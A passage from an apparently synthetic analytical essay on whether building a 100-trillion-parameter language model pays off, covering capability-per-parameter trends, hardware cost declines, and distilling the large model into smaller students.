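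Progress in training methods is another reason to prefer a smaller model. Li cites a finding that capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months. At that rate, a new model with 10 trillion parameters could match an older one with 100 trillion within a year. In his own example, the same tenfold reduction takes about three years, with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matching a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. At either rate, a lead in reasoning that came from size alone would probably be temporary, while a lead in stored facts would last longer.

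Erdil's argument has good replies, including his own point that larger models probably gain more from a growing reasoning budget. Extra attempts don't help a model that has no chance of succeeding on any of them. Hardware progress also makes large models affordable for more tasks. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, what cost $3,000 in December 2024 would cost $300 by late 2030. Some customers might pay that for a difficult scientific or engineering problem, even if they used a smaller model for everything else.

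Erdil calls his argument speculation and says not to put much weight on it. The argument seems right for ordinary use, where most questions don't need what only the larger model could provide. It is less convincing for a few very valuable problems, because no one has compared a model of this size with a smaller one given the same budget.

### Using the model only as a teacher

A developer could avoid most of the serving cost by keeping the large model private and distilling it into smaller ones. The smaller models would be trained to match the probabilities that the large model gives to possible next tokens. Recording these probabilities by running the large model once over 30 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a third of its training compute. The run could be quick because the model would process existing text instead of generating it one token at a time.

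Distillation can preserve much of a larger system's advantage. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single model with an eighth of the total parameters. The smaller model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of that smaller size, and it beat the limit they had estimated for infinitely large single models.

But the teacher in this experiment was an ensemble of small models, so the result is not evidence that a giant teacher is needed. Kim and colleagues also found that a model with 300 million parameters could improve a student of the same size. And a 10-trillion-parameter model trained directly on 300 trillion tokens has a lower predicted loss than the 100-trillion-parameter teacher in case C. That teacher would be worth its cost only if it had learned rare skills that the student could learn from it but not from the text.

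Facts are the hardest thing to transfer through distillation. By the capacity estimates above, a student with a trillion parameters can store at most a hundredth of what its teacher can. Distillation would therefore make the model cheaper to use, but the student would lose most of the teacher's clearest advantage, its capacity to store facts.
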